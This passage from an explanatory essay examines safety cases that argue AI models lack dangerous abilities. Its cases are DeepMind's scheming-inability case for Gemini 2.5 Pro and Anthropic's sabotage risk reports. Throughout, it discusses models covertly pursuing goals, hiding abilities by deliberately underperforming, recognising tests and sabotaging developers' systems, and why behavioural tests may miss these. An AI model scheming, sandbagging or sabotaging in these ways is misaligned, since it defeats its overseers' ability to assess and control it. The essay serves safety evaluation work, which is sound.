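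Finding no relevant structure in a model is only weak evidence that it lacks a capability. Searches for a San Francisco neuron in CLIP and for a simple representation of the board in Othello-GPT both failed at first, though the models had the information. Internal evidence can therefore weaken an inability argument more easily than it can support one.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's intentions. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed it in detail. The argument has two steps:

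1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model used inside the company would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its setting and being able to use them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

For the second step, DeepMind relied on the model's poor results in five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

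An argument of this form can still hold if it is wrong about one ability. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has each ability despite its test results, and the two chances are independent, the chance that it has both is 1 per cent. But if the same poor elicitation could have hidden both, the chance could be as high as 10 per cent. The reviewers also argue that a model's surroundings might supply what it lacks, for instance if its prompt contains facts it would otherwise have had to work out. They advise DeepMind to argue that the model lacks both abilities.

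Six people spent about a day a week for three months on the review, using Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases. They weighed each piece of evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. They gave their verdicts in words rather than as likelihood ratios, because the numbers would have been too subjective and much of the evidence overlapped.

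They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show stealth or situational awareness on DeepMind's tests, and only weak support for the claim that it lacks these abilities in deployment. A model might fail a stealth test because it plans badly, or a situational awareness test because it uses tools badly, and better software around the model could make up for either weakness. The tests mostly examined the model by itself and in single sessions, so they could miss an ability that depends on memory or other tools. Nine of the eleven awareness tests also measured essentially the same skill, so together they provided less evidence than eleven tests of different skills would have.

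The reviewers also note that DeepMind did not use interpretability methods. The tests record only what the model does, so they can't distinguish a model that lacks situational awareness from one that has it but doesn't act on it. The safety case also gives no argument that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. Internal evidence might have revealed a hidden ability, but using it to prove that the ability was absent would have been much harder.

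Another objection is to the first step, where DeepMind assumed that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable stealth. The reviewers reply that people have caused great damage without stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

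These examples are good evidence against the broad wording of DeepMind's main claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". They are less directly relevant to the narrower argument about scheming, since both were accidents. Knight Capital's loss is also below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, which they had to choose themselves because DeepMind's case did not define the term.

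Google DeepMind's safety case is unclear about whether "internal deployment" covers only DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months. But developers are trying to improve some of the abilities involved, such as planning and understanding a situation, which make a model more useful and may also make it better at stealth.

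Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case by the standards of a decision to deploy a dangerous system, and tried to show that the system was unsafe. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for such a decision or meant it as research. If it was research, some of their demands are heavy. They praise DeepMind for stating its argument openly, releasing the tests and listing many of the doubts itself. Their main finding, that failing certain tests is weaker evidence that a model would fail in a different setting with more help, doesn't depend on the standard they chose.

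In a follow-up, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider how a customer might use such a case. They imagine a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They started from DeepMind's argument and found that many of its defeaters would be fatal to the safety case if inability were the only reason to think the agent safe. They therefore developed a second argument based on oversight of the agent's code. If one argument fails, harm need not follow, provided that the same mistake doesn't undermine both.

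### Risk reports in 2026

Developers also combine several kinds of argument in their risk reports. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might use its access to an organisation's systems to sabotage the organisation. Anthropic's staff use the model heavily for coding and generating data. The company argues that the model has no dangerous, coherent goals that would make sabotage more likely, and that it isn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence.

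The statement about deception is an inability claim that supports other claims in the argument. If it were false, good behaviour in tests would be much weaker evidence about the model's goals. Internal signs of a relevant ability to deceive would therefore cast doubt on more than one part of the argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, bases its argument about sabotage partly on experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates and a pre-release assessment of the model's behaviour. It also considers how hard researchers find it to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models, even on purpose. A case with several such supports depends less on any single test, although one mistaken assumption about training could weaken more than one support.

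In March, the outside evaluator METR (2026) judged that the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's case, about catastrophic risk from models automating research and development, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version and wrote an updated review to cover the changes.

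For its own risk report, METR (2026) weighed incidents involving AI agents, the incentives in companies' training processes, companies' attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and experiments on models that researchers had deliberately made flawed. It also counted a noteworthy absence of evidence, but put little weight on artificial demonstrations or on benchmarks of how models tend to behave. Most of this evidence concerns behaviour and training. Findings about a model's internals can add to it by showing whether a test measured what its designers intended.

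Outside evaluators have often lacked the access this requires. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model, shortly before release, is not enough, because the model may already have caused harm inside the company and the risk also depends on the company's procedures and monitoring. Models may also recognise when they are being tested, which Apollo links to the need for deeper access to their internals. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors who would work inside the company. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so evidence from model internals may play a larger part in future assessments.

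Any conclusion about inability also needs an expiry date. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and an unreleased model scored 62.8 per cent on a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. A score alone doesn't establish that a model could do a researcher's job, but a rise of this size is a reason to repeat the elicitation before applying an old inability argument to a new model.

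### The same evidence in both arguments

The table shows how each kind of evidence bears on the two arguments.

| Evidence | Safety rests on the model doing a task reliably | Safety rests on the model being unable to do something harmful |
|---|---|---|
| One failed test | Counts against the claim, especially if the error is strange | Gives little reassurance |
| Repeated failures after thorough elicitation | Usually defeat the claim | Are the main support for the claim, within the conditions tested |
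| One genuine success | Adds one clean test | Refutes the claim that the model can't do it |
| *n* independent tests without a failure | Support a failure rate below about 3/*n* | Refute the claim if the tests required the harmful ability |
| An auxiliary factor that explains the failures | Helps only if the developer removes it and tests again | Is a defeater, because someone else may remove it |
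| A successful probe | Can't excuse failures, but may suggest a repair | Is a defeater that calls for more elicitation |
| An intervention showing that the model uses the structure | Helps predict failures, but can't replace tests | Is a stronger defeater |
| A search that finds no relevant structure | May suggest that good scores come from a shortcut | Gives weak reassurance, because the search may have missed it |
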